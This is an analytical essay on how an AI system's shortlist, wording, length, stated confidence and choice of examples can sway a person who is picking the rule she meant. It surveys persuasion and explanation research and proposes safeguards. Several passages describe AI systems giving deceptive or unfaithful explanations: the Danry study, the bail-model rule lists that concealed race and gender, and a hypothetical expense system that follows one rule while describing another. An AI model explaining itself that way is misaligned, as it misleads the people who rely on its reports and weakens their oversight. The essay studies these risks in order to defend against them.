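| None (GPT-4 answers directly) | 17 |
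| GPT-4's summary of its own 64 | 30 |
| Human choice from GPT-4's 64 | 33 |
| Written by people | 45 |

The annotators found a correct hypothesis for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. For the other 51, even a perfect judge would have had no correct hypothesis to choose. Of the 49 hypotheses the annotators selected, 33 (67%) led to a correct program. GPT-4 sometimes wrote a faulty program from a correct hypothesis, and the failures could also include some bad picks, so the 67% doesn't measure how well people picked.

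Summarising hypotheses can unintentionally remove the right rule from a shortlist. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes dropped the correct hypothesis and often made the remaining ones vague. For one puzzle, the annotator chose the hypothesis that the coloured shape should be copied so that it became twice as wide. The summary's instruction was to "expand or duplicate" shapes "according to the specified pattern", without specifying the pattern. An expense system that summarised its 64 rules in this way might offer "claims with something irregular about them". The manager would probably agree with that, but the answer would give the system almost no information.

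This is direct evidence about drawing up a shortlist but weaker evidence about the manager's choice. The annotators were solving somebody else's puzzle, and they could reject a bad hypothesis by checking it against the examples. All but one of the programs that reproduced every example pair also gave the right answer for the new grid, so fitting the examples was nearly enough to show that a program was right. But all 64 expense rules fit the manager's claims, and 63 of them are wrong. Newer models are also far better at these puzzles than GPT-4 was, so they should leave out the right hypothesis less often when the examples determine it. But they are no better able to identify which of several fitting rules a manager had in mind.

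### Persuasion with models

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents a theory of persuasion in which one party supplies interpretations and another chooses among them. The audience already has the data, whereas most economic theories of persuasion are about giving people new information. The persuader offers a model, meaning an account of how the data came about, and the audience adopts the model that makes the data most likely.

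In the main example, an entrepreneur has started five companies. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. An investor, who at first considers every success rate equally plausible, wants to predict the sixth. In truth, one success rate governs all the companies, so she should give the sixth a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants her money tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the chance to 80%. The investor adopts this story because it fits the past results better. Their probability is 8.3% under the story and 1.7% under the truth.

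Formally, the audience adopts the proposed model m over its default model d if

Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ₀)

Here h is the data and μ₀ is the audience's prior belief about what it wants to know, such as the entrepreneur's success rate. Each side of the formula is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the possible success rates with weights given by μ₀. If the two sides are equal, the audience adopts the persuader's model.

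The condition limits what a persuader can achieve. Suppose Pat believes that 20% of investment funds are good, and that a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns in a given year while a bad one has a 25% chance. He therefore expects high returns from 35% of funds. A fund he is considering did well last year. If a broker tells him that only good funds do well, that would mean at most 20% of funds have high returns. The broker's claim makes the fund's high returns less likely than Pat's own view does, so he rejects it as too good to be true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a persuader cannot raise the audience's belief in any possibility above its prior probability divided by the probability of the data under the default model. For Pat, the limit is 20% / 35%, or 57%. If he had believed that only 10% of funds were good, it would have been 33%.

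A persuader therefore faces a tradeoff between how well a model fits the data and how far it changes people's beliefs, because a model that makes the data unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds. Persuaders have the most room when the audience's own view explains the data badly, which often happens when the data are noisy. More data can even help persuaders if the data are open to interpretation, because a longer record contains more chance patterns to explain.

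Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably lead people to the truth. The audience adopts whichever proposed model fits the data best, and no model can fit better than one under which the data were inevitable. Competition therefore pushes persuaders towards models that explain everything in hindsight and leave people believing roughly what they believed before. Adding persuaders can even make the audience abandon a true belief it would have kept with fewer. A persuader who wants the audience to believe the truth may do better with a false model that overfits the data and happens to lead to the right conclusion.

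The expense system is in a similar position to these persuaders, whether or not it has goals. The manager knows which claims she has marked, and the system suggests explanations for why she marked them. If she made no mistakes, every candidate fits her labels equally well, so the theory matters only when some of her labels are wrong.

### An exception made to fit a mistake

Suppose the manager has marked ten claims and got one wrong. She meant to apply the rule "no receipt", but in a hurry she passed a claim for a train ticket that had no receipt. Each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The system compares R2 with "no receipt, unless the claim is for train travel", a rule that makes an exception for the mistake. None of the other nine claims was for train travel.

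| | "No receipt" | "No receipt, unless for train travel" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Probability of the ten labels | 0.95⁹ × 0.05 = 0.032 | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 |

The two rules agree on nine of the ten claims, so only the tenth affects how their fit compares. The rule with the exception fits that claim better by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. An audience that judged only by fit, as in the basic theory, would choose the wrong rule.

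R2 can remain the better choice only if the manager has other reasons to prefer it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the labels divides the odds on R2 over the train exception by 19. If R2 was 100 times as plausible as the train exception beforehand, it still has an 84% chance of being the right one of the two. If it was 19 times as plausible, the two rules are now equally likely, and if it was 4 times as plausible, its chance falls to 17%. In a footnote, Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an extension of their theory that allows for this, in which people give less weight to models they find implausible or needlessly complex.

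A single mistake is more misleading when the manager makes fewer of them. If only 1% of her labels are wrong, the exception fits 99 times better, because a mistake is then a less likely explanation of the odd label. Even at a 5% error rate, 40% of managers who mark ten claims will get at least one wrong.

A system that lists only rules matching every label would drop R2 from the shortlist, so the system should also keep simple rules that miss a label or two, and tell the manager which labels they miss. It should be cautious about suggesting exceptions that it found by searching. A mislabelled claim always differs from the others in some feature, such as the day, the amount or the employee's name, so the system could have found an exception whichever claim she had mislabelled. In the theory, audiences don't take into account this freedom to fit the story to the facts.

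If the manager sees a second train ticket without a receipt and flags it, the two rules become equally likely again, because that label is 19 times more likely under R2. If the manager flags a third, R2 is ahead by 19 to 1.

### Experiments on choosing between models

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with participants who played financial advisers and investors. Both saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that its chief executive had changed once during that time and that the success rate was constant under each one. The adviser sent the investor an account of when the change happened and what the two success rates were, and the investor estimated the current rate. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate. In the basic version, investors didn't know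 which kind of adviser they had.

Advisers shifted investors' estimates in the direction that earned the advisers more money, even when both sides knew the adviser had no extra information. Advisers also made their claims look better supported. For example, an adviser who wanted a high estimate could choose an earlier or later year for the change of executive, so that the new executive appeared to have had more good years. When the experimenters made an account fit the data worse, investors were less likely to believe it.

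In one part of the experiment, investors saw the true account next to an adviser's and chose the one they thought was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's 49% of the time, so they picked the true account about as often as they would have by chance. Competition had some benefit, though, because advisers made more moderate claims when the rival account fitted the data better. Barron and Fries also tested three changes to the set-up that might have protected investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

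People rely on fit even when no one is trying to persuade them. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, showed participants two bags, A and B, with six balls in each. One of two "robots", chosen at random, had filled both bags. Participants knew how each robot would have filled them, but not which one had. They saw one ball from a randomly chosen bag and estimated the chance that it was bag A. They also received the correct estimate for each robot, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each robot.

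In about a third of the estimates, people put all the weight on the robot that made the ball's colour more likely, and in another 12% they put all of it on the other robot. Only 8% of the estimates matched the correct calculation, which gives both robots some weight. Adding a third robot whose estimate was the correct answer didn't change the pattern, so putting the best answer on the list was again not enough to make people choose it.

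One pair of robots that Aina and Schneider use as an illustration shows how the make-up of a list can decide the outcome:

| | Purple balls in A | Purple balls in B | Chance of A after a purple ball | Chance of A after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 25% | 63% |
| Robot 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 83% | 17% |
| Correct answer | | | 60% | 43% |

A purple ball is more likely under Robot 2, and an orange ball is more likely under Robot 1. Someone who always trusts the better-fitting robot therefore estimates an 83% chance of bag A after a purple ball and 63% after an orange one, so she becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees. When participants met the same pair of robots twice and saw a different colour each time, half of their pairs of estimates showed this kind of error, with both estimates above or both below the 50% they started from. Whoever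 chooses the pair of models can therefore push people towards a conclusion without knowing what the evidence will be.

These experiments are closer to the manager's task than most studies of AI advice, because people were weighing general accounts of the data. But, as in those studies, nobody was recalling a rule of their own, and the accounts came from other participants or the experimenters, not an AI. The results should apply best to managers who made mistakes in their labels and have no clear rule in mind.

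The theory is also too pessimistic in assuming that people can't come up with models of their own. In an experiment in *Extracting Models From Data Sets* (Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024), participants studied data with almost no information about its source and identified the correct pattern of correlations 61% of the time. This is a reason to ask the manager for her own rule before showing her any others. If she writes "no receipt", the system can add it to the list, and even a vague attempt would show which features she was thinking about.

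### Safeguards for the shortlist

The simplest safeguard is to add "none of these" to the list. The annotators in *Hypothesis Search* could reject all 64 hypotheses, and for 51 puzzles they did. If they had been forced to choose, they would have approved a wrong hypothesis each time. Managers may use the option less often than they should, since people in the capture-the-flag experiment tended to approve whatever rule they were shown. Like any rejection without an example, "none of these" also gives the system little information, so the system should ask managers who choose it for a claim that the listed rules get wrong. A $40 taxi fare from a Tuesday, without a receipt, would rule out R1, R3 and their combination and cut the 64 rules to 32.

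Collecting rules from several systems can also guard against omission. If each of three systems has a 30% chance of missing the right rule and their misses are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all miss the same rules, the chance stays at 30%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that different language models may interpret ambiguous terms in the same way. They cite a finding that models asked to name prominent people in various fields converge on the same small set. Systems from different companies may therefore be far from independent.

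The manager also shouldn't treat a rule as confirmed because several systems propose it. In the search about twins, two of Google's automatic answers came from the same web page, but at a glance they looked like two sources agreeing because they gave identical figures in slightly different formats. Disagreement was more useful in a search that Glassman and colleagues describe, for the recommended dose of folate in pregnancy. Two answers differed by a factor of ten, which prompted the searcher to open both sources. She found that the higher dose was for women at higher risk, a distinction she hadn't thought to ask about. A combined shortlist should therefore keep the rules on which the systems differ, instead of ranking rules by how many systems propose them.

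The system should merge duplicate rules so that versions of one idea don't crowd the list. To find duplicates, it should run the rules on a large set of claims and group those that give the same verdicts. "Over $500" and "large claims, above $500" would become one entry. "Over $500" and "$500 or more" differ on a claim for exactly $500, so the system should merge them only if that difference doesn't matter to the manager. It shouldn't merge rules just because they agree on past claims. R1 and R2 agree on every claim she has marked, and merging them would hide the choice she needs to make.

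Random order stops the system from consistently favouring one rule, but it doesn't make inattentive people read the rules. In the earlier example, 86 managers chose correctly with R2 on top and 56 with R1 on top, so random order gives an average of 71 correct choices. If the system's own ranking puts the right rule first 80% of the time, using that ranking gives 80. Random order is therefore worth using, despite producing fewer correct choices in this case, when nobody has checked the ranking or there is reason to suspect it. It also allows the effect of position on people's choices to be measured, which is the basis of randomised tests for steering.

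A more ambitious safeguard is a prediction set, a shortlist with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the right answer. It is usually built by a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the company has records of 99 managers whose intended rules it knows. For each manager, the system ranks its candidate rules and records the position of the intended one. It then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 positions. If that is 4, the system shows every new manager its top four rules. The list will contain the intended rule at least 90% of the time, as long as the 99 earlier managers and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order.

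The guarantee is an average over managers, so the list could contain the right rule 98% of the time for managers with simple rules and 60% of the time for those with unusual ones. It also covers only whether the right rule is on the list. If managers pick that rule 85% of the time when it is there, about 77% of managers end up with it.

The method works well for a fixed set of answers, such as 20 diagnoses, because the right answer always has a position in the ranking. It can fail when the rules are open-ended, because a language model that writes its own candidates may never write the right one. If the model missed the intended rule as often as GPT-4 did in *Hypothesis Search*, about half of the 99 managers would have no position to record. Even a list of all the model's candidates would include the right rule only about 49% of the time, so no cut-off could reach 90%. To meet that target,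 the list would have to contain every possible rule.

The company would also have to know which rule each of the 99 managers had meant, and decide whether "no receipt" counts as the same rule as "no proof of payment". It could not use managers who worked out their rule while reading the shortlist, because they had no settled rule beforehand. A company could still use the method to promise something narrower, such as a 90% chance that the list includes the intended rule if the system has written it. The list would then need a "none of these" option for the remaining cases.

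## How wording, length and argument affect the choice

Suppose R2 is on the shortlist and the manager reads every entry. The system still has to word each rule, and people accept a rule more often under some wordings than others, even when the rule flags the same claims.

Most experiments on wording have people judge whether a fact is true, so they apply to the manager only by analogy. In the study closest to her situation, law students read a list of rules and then decided whether to trust a model for bail decisions.

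### Two descriptions of one rule

Here is a plain description of R1:

> Flag a claim if its total is more than $500. Pass every other claim.

And here is a persuasive one:

> I am confident that one simple principle, high-value exposure control, is behind your decisions. You flag a claim if its total is more than $500 and pass every other claim. This prevents costly losses by catching the claims that deserve a second look. Every claim you flagged was for more than $500.

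The system flags the same claims under either description. The table marks what the second one adds and gives a matching phrase for R2.

| Feature | In the description of R1 | Equivalent for R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical vocabulary | "High-value exposure control" | "Documentary compliance control" |
| Stated confidence | "I am confident" | The same words |
| Claim of simplicity | "the one simple principle behind your decisions" | The same words |
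| Loss framing | "prevents costly losses" | The same words |
| Vagueness | "the claims that deserve a second look" | The same words |
| Argument from fit | "Every claim you flagged was for more than $500" | "Every claim you flagged lacked a receipt" |
| Length | 53 words instead of 14 | Any length the system likes |

None of these additions helps the manager decide between R1 and R2. The plain description also has an advantage, since it is easier to read, so if the system described one rule plainly and the other persuasively, it would be hard to predict which rule the presentation would favor.

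### Reasons for wrong answers

People sometimes accept a reason without weighing it. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer and colleagues had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 93% agreed when the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With twenty pages, only 24% agreed, with or without that reason. People seem to have paid more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait.

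Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how AI-written reasons affect people's belief in news headlines. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and about half of its labels were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only the label, and the other 300 also read a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone could then change their ratings.

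Wrong labels given without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding reasons for the wrong labels had a smaller effect, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive reasons than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The two kinds of reason were similar in length, tone and reading level. But the researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale rather than from persuasion. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest reason, but down three after a deceptive one.

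An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), included a further 610 people who judged trivia statements. For them, deceptive reasons had no significant effect beyond that of the wrong labels. This may be because the labels alone changed beliefs so much, by 2.57 points for true statements, that the reasons could add little.

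A reason that did not support its label raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than one that did, although the corresponding effect for true headlines was not significant. Participants who claimed more knowledge of a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive reason.

The manager might similarly notice that "every claim you flagged was for more than $500" doesn't favour R1 over R2, but only if she remembers that those claims also lacked receipts. A description of R1 doesn't remind her of that.

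### Ease of reading and simplicity

Statements tend to seem truer when they are easier to take in, a property psychologists call processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to see against a white background. People judged the easily visible statements true more often than chance, but not the others. Repetition also increases fluency. In *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies and found that repeating a statement made it seem truer by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A system that repeats "over $500" in a heading, a description and a closing argument could make that detail seem truer.

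There is less evidence for AI text. In a retrospective analysis of their headline data, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive reasons lowered belief in true headlines slightly more when they were easier to read. The effect was barely statistically significant, and they found no similar effect for false headlines.

People also favour simple explanations. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo told participants about an alien with two symptoms, which could be caused by one disease or by two diseases causing one symptom each. Participants preferred the single disease and chose the pair only when they had disproportionately strong evidence that it was more likely.

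A preference for simplicity can mislead people. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 aliens has the disease that causes both symptoms, that 1 in 20 has each of the other two diseases, and that those two occur independently. Then 1 in 400 aliens has both of the other diseases, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. A preference for simplicity would still lead people to favor the single disease. Similarly, a manager whose real rule was "no receipt, unless the claim is for mileage" might accept R2 because it is simpler.

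People don't always want the shortest explanation from an AI. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had people choose between explanations of why they had seen an online advertisement or why a lender had made a decision about their loan. Some explanations listed three factors and others six, and participants were willing to accept the more complex ones. But they chose the explanation they would like to receive, which may differ from the one they would believe.

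### Length and stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied both length and stated confidence. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and PaLM 2. All three models are now well behind the best.

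In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 59% to 60% for people's estimates and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

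The other 179 people saw altered explanations. Each began with a sentence describing the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Some explanations had only this sentence, with a median length of 9 words, while others added a short or long argument. Depending on the model, the median length was 24 to 34 words for short arguments and 64 to 115 for long ones.

Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of certainty. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with bare statements (57%).

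Length by itself may matter less to a manager who cares about the result. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984), students read three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. If the exam would not affect them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. If they might have to take it, nine arguments persuaded them more than three when the arguments were strong, but less when they were weak.

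Longer deceptive reasons may also have backfired in the headline experiment. When the headline was true, each extra word in a deceptive reason against it left belief about 0.03 points higher. Danry and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines. They used only 28 headlines, and the longer reasons may have differed from the shorter ones in other ways. Steyvers and colleagues varied length deliberately, so their result is stronger evidence of its effect.

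Stated confidence had a large effect in all three experiments where Steyvers and colleagues altered the models' wording. People gave higher estimates of accuracy when the wording was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and higher still when it was "sure". This effect can help people judge answers. When the researchers reanalyzed only the responses where stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a reanalysis, it did not test how people would respond to a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

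The manager's examples fit all three rules, so the benefit to her depends on the system's outside knowledge. When the system says "I'm 90% sure", the statement is informative if managers meant the proposed rule in about 90% of such cases. A company can check this against its records, but the manager can't from one screen.

### Technical words, framing and vagueness

Irrelevant technical language can make a bad explanation more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked 81 adults without training in neuroscience to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. Some explanations were good and others merely restated the finding, and half of each kind mentioned irrelevant brain areas. These mentions raised their average rating of bad explanations from about −0.7 to 0.2, hardly changed their rating of good ones, and did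 not mislead experts.

The manager is an expert on her own rule but may not be an expert on "exposure control". Long words can also put readers off. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) found that needlessly long words made readers think the writer less intelligent. The closest evidence on AI text is Danry and colleagues' reading-ease result, since their formula scores long words as harder to read. They found no sign that difficult wording is more persuasive, but they did not test jargon separately.

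Framing means describing the same thing in terms of gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people about a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. An expense system can likewise describe the same rule as flagging 5% of claims or as letting 95% through.

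The nearest result for AI explanations comes from Ramon and colleagues, who compared lists of the factors behind a decision with statements of what would have changed it, such as a higher income. People generally disliked the second kind of explanation, but less so after a refusal. The researchers had predicted this, because after a refusal the statement describes how to get a better outcome. The two kinds also contain different information, so the result is not purely a framing effect.

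Vague descriptions are hard to reject because readers supply their own meaning. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 students the same personality sketch but told each student it was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Language models can produce this kind of text without being asked to, as GPT-4 did when it summarised rules for grid puzzles in *Hypothesis Search*. Managers who mean R1 and managers who mean R2 could all accept the description "claims that deserve a second look".

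### A faithful description of a rule people would reject

A description can also match almost all of a system's decisions and still hide the reason for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that such a description can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise refuse to use.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students most strongly opposed using race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

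The model was itself a list of if-then rules, so some students could read it directly. The researchers also made three other rule lists that imitated its verdicts. They measured each list's fidelity, which is the share of defendants for whom the list and the model agree:

fidelity = 1 − Pr(E(x) ≠ B(x))

Here B is the model, E is the rule list that describes it, and x is a defendant drawn from the data. Each of 41 students saw one of the four lists and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

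| What students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail history and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First description | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second description | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third description | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each list had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large. The students' comments also showed that they were mainly looking for race and gender. They had all read a warning that the descriptions showed correlations, not causes.

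The method works because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a description can mislead even with perfect fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's output on every case in the data. In their proof, two features always have the same value in those cases. The model uses the forbidden feature and the description uses the acceptable one, so their outputs would differ only on new cases where the features differ.

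The same thing could happen with expense claims. Suppose the system really follows R1 but tells the manager it follows R2. Among 1,000 past claims, 100 were over $500, and 95 of those had no receipt. Of the 900 smaller claims, 5 had no receipt. The two rules disagree on 10 claims, so the description's fidelity is 99%. Then the company tells staff to attach receipts to large claims, and 80 of the next 100 large claims have one. The system flags all 100, 80 of them wrongly by the manager's rule. If nothing else has changed, fidelity is still 91.5%, because both rules pass most of the small claims.

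This danger disappears if the system runs the same rule it shows her. It arises when a neural network produces the verdicts and a separate text describes them, because the text can be misleading without affecting the verdicts, just as a misleading comment in a program doesn't affect what the code does.

The bail study is close to direct evidence because people read whole sets of rules and decided whether to adopt a model. But they were judging whether the model was acceptable, whereas the manager is trying to recognise her own rule. She may also have no list of forbidden features to prompt her to look for what is missing.

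Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students question the model through different descriptions, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. This result is encouraging, but six people are far too few to establish that questioning works. A later experiment, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), compared models that used gender directly with models that used stand-ins for it. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. Telling people about the bias and the link between the stand-in and gender helped them recognise the indirect bias. A manager would similarly need to know that large claims usually lack receipts before she could suspect that one rule was a stand-in for the other.

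### When good wording is evidence

Favoring a fluent or simple rule is sometimes reasonable. A rule may read easily because it matches the way the manager already thinks, in which case the ease is a sign that she has found her own rule. Simple rules are also a sensible first guess, since people are more likely to have "no receipt" in mind than a rule with exceptions for particular days and employees.

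A feature of a description, such as clarity, is evidence that a rule is right only if it appears more often with right rules than with wrong ones. Suppose a colleague writes clear descriptions for 90% of right rules and 30% of wrong ones, perhaps because he struggles to explain ideas he hasn't thought through. A clear description from him then triples the odds that the rule is right (90 / 30). If a language model can describe any rule clearly with little effort, and does so for 90% of both right and wrong rules, a clear description from it leaves the odds unchanged (90 / 90).

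Simplicity is harder to fake if the rule itself is simple, not just its name. Of the 64 rules that fit the manager's examples, only R1, R2 and R3 depend on a single feature. If managers usually have single-feature rules in mind, simplicity is good evidence for these three over the other 61, but it can't help her choose among the three.

A system that can invent terms can make any rule look simple. "Over $500 and filed on a weekend" becomes "weekend splurges", and a rule with four exceptions becomes "irregular spending". If simplicity were measured by counting words, the system could score better just by coining names. It is fairer to translate every rule into the same basic vocabulary, here the amount, the receipt and the day, and then count the conditions. The count still depends partly on the vocabulary chosen. If the company's software already had a category called "weekend splurges",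 that rule would need only one condition.

An argument can also contain evidence. "Your finance department requires receipts for every claim" is a reason to favour R2, and if it is true, the system can't produce an equally good argument for R1. The manager should ask whether the statement would apply equally well to a rival rule, and whether she can check it.

### Safeguards and what they remove

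The main aim should be to treat the rules equally, because the earlier calculation suggested that explaining only the wrong rule would do far more damage than explaining both. Each safeguard below reduces unequal treatment but also takes away something the manager could use.

A fixed template is the easiest to apply. The system could write every rule as "Flag a claim if [condition], unless [exception]. Pass every other claim." The template leaves no room for claims of confidence, appeals to loss or arguments from fit. The system also needs a fixed glossary, or it could still fill the slot for R1 with "serious spending" and the slot for R2 with "missing paperwork".

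The template removes reasons, including good ones such as the finance department's policy. It may also leave out definitions, so the manager can't tell whether a card statement counts as a receipt. The template also can't express a rule that needs a condition outside the glossary. The company could put definitions and checkable facts in a separate field with the same format for every rule.

Making the options equally long is meant to counter the bias that Steyvers and colleagues found. This may work, since Marusich and colleagues cite evidence that telling language models to write less can make their text less persuasive. But the system can't cut "no receipt, unless the claim is for mileage" to the length of "no receipt" without changing the verdicts. It could pad the shorter rule instead, but the manager would have more to read, and length would no longer reflect that only one rule has an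 exception. It is better to limit the supporting text to the same number of words for each rule and let the rules be as long as they need to be.

Another option is to have the rules described by a person or another model that isn't told which one the system favours. This writer should receive each rule as a formal expression or a table of verdicts, because the system's own prose might reveal its preference. The descriptions can then use natural language without the system writing a better one for its favourite. However, this also removes the system's information about which rule is likely to be right, unless a calibrated probability is shown separately.

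A blind writer may still prefer one rule, such as "over $500", and describe it better. A second model from the same company may share the first model's biases. A company could check for leaks by giving readers the finished descriptions and asking them to guess the system's favourite. With three rules on each shortlist, readers who can't tell should be right about 100 times in 300. If they were right 130 times, the descriptions would almost certainly contain clues to the favourite. Blind writing would not have helped the law students, however, because a neutral writer given a misleading rule list would have described the wrong rules neutrally.

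The most drastic safeguard replaces the reasons with verdicts, showing the manager how each rule decides the same set of claims. She can compare those verdicts with her own without reading any argument, but she loses the general idea that connects them. If the screen showed verdicts for only five of the eight kinds of claim, 2³ = 8 different rules would produce the same display, because the other three verdicts could go either way. She would need the rule itself, in template form, to know how it treats those three.

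Experiments with AI explanations that include examples give mixed support for this approach. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples were better than people who saw a list of important features at switching from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one. But when the AI was wrong, they were worse than people who saw no explanation at sticking to their own right answer, by between 1.0% and 24.6%.

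*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports better results for examples. In both of its tasks, people were more accurate with examples than with lists of features, and some overrode the AI after noticing that similar cases had different outcomes. Examples in this kind of explanation are cases that resemble the one being decided. The manager would instead see the results of applying a rule to claims she can judge herself, which should make the rule's mistakes easier to spot.

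## How the choice of examples can mislead

The manager can look at what a rule does to particular claims instead of reading the system's prose, but the system still chooses the claims. It might illustrate R1 ("over $500") with a $900 claim filed on a Sunday without a receipt. R1 flags this claim and so would she, but R2 ("no receipt") and R3 ("filed at a weekend") flag it too. The example therefore gives her no reason to prefer R1 to the other two, although it feels like evidence for R1.

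She would flag the Sunday claim whichever of the three rules she meant, so her verdict doesn't help identify the right one. Its likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds between two rules, is 1, and ten more claims of this kind wouldn't help either. A clear description also has a likelihood ratio of 1 if right and wrong rules are equally likely to have one.

A system can pick such claims without trying to mislead anyone. In the earlier example, R1 flags 100 of the 1,000 past claims, and 95 of those 100 have no receipt. If the system picks five of the 100 at random, there is a 77% chance that none of the five has a receipt. A manager who meant R2 would then agree with how R1 classifies every example on her screen.

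### The 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason studied a similar problem in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he said whether it fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 found it eventually. Those six made 1.79 proposals that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with only 0.24 among people whose first announcement was wrong.

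If the rule is "increasing numbers", someone who guesses "increasing by 2" might try 6-8-10 and then 20-22-24, and hear yes both times. No triple that fits their guess can reveal the mistake, because numbers that increase by 2 always increase. A yes to 2-4-7 would reveal it, because those numbers don't increase by 2.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy. People test a rule on cases where they expect it to say yes. Klayman and Ha distinguish this from avoiding evidence against the rule, since a positive test can also prove a rule wrong. Whether it can do so depends on how the proposed rule relates to the true one. For a manager who meant "no receipt", the possibilities are:

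| Proposed rule | Can a claim it flags prove it wrong? | Can a claim it passes prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "No receipt and over $500" (too narrow) | No | Yes, a $40 taxi fare without a receipt |
| "Over $500" (overlapping) | Yes, a $900 hotel bill with a receipt | Yes, the same taxi fare |
| "No receipt or over $500" (too broad) | Yes, the same hotel bill | No |
| "No receipt" (correct) | No | No |

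Klayman and Ha also describe a fifth possibility, in which the two rules have no cases in common. That can't happen here because every candidate flags the claims that the manager flagged. Wason designed his task so that people's first guesses would be too narrow, the only situation where positive tests can never reveal a mistake.

In many other situations, positive tests are sensible. Suppose the manager would flag a share t of all claims, and the proposed rule flags the same share. The rule then makes as many wrong flags as wrong passes. If t is below one half, the wrong flags are easier to find because they are among fewer claims. Klayman and Ha's formula for this case is

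z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t) / t

Here z⁺ is the share of the rule's flags that are wrong, and z⁻ is the share of its passes that are wrong. In the 1,000 past claims, R1 and R2 each flag 100, so t is 10%. For R1, 5 of the 100 flags and 5 of the 900 passes are wrong. R1 is therefore nine times as likely to be wrong about a claim it flags as about one it passes (5% against 0.56%).

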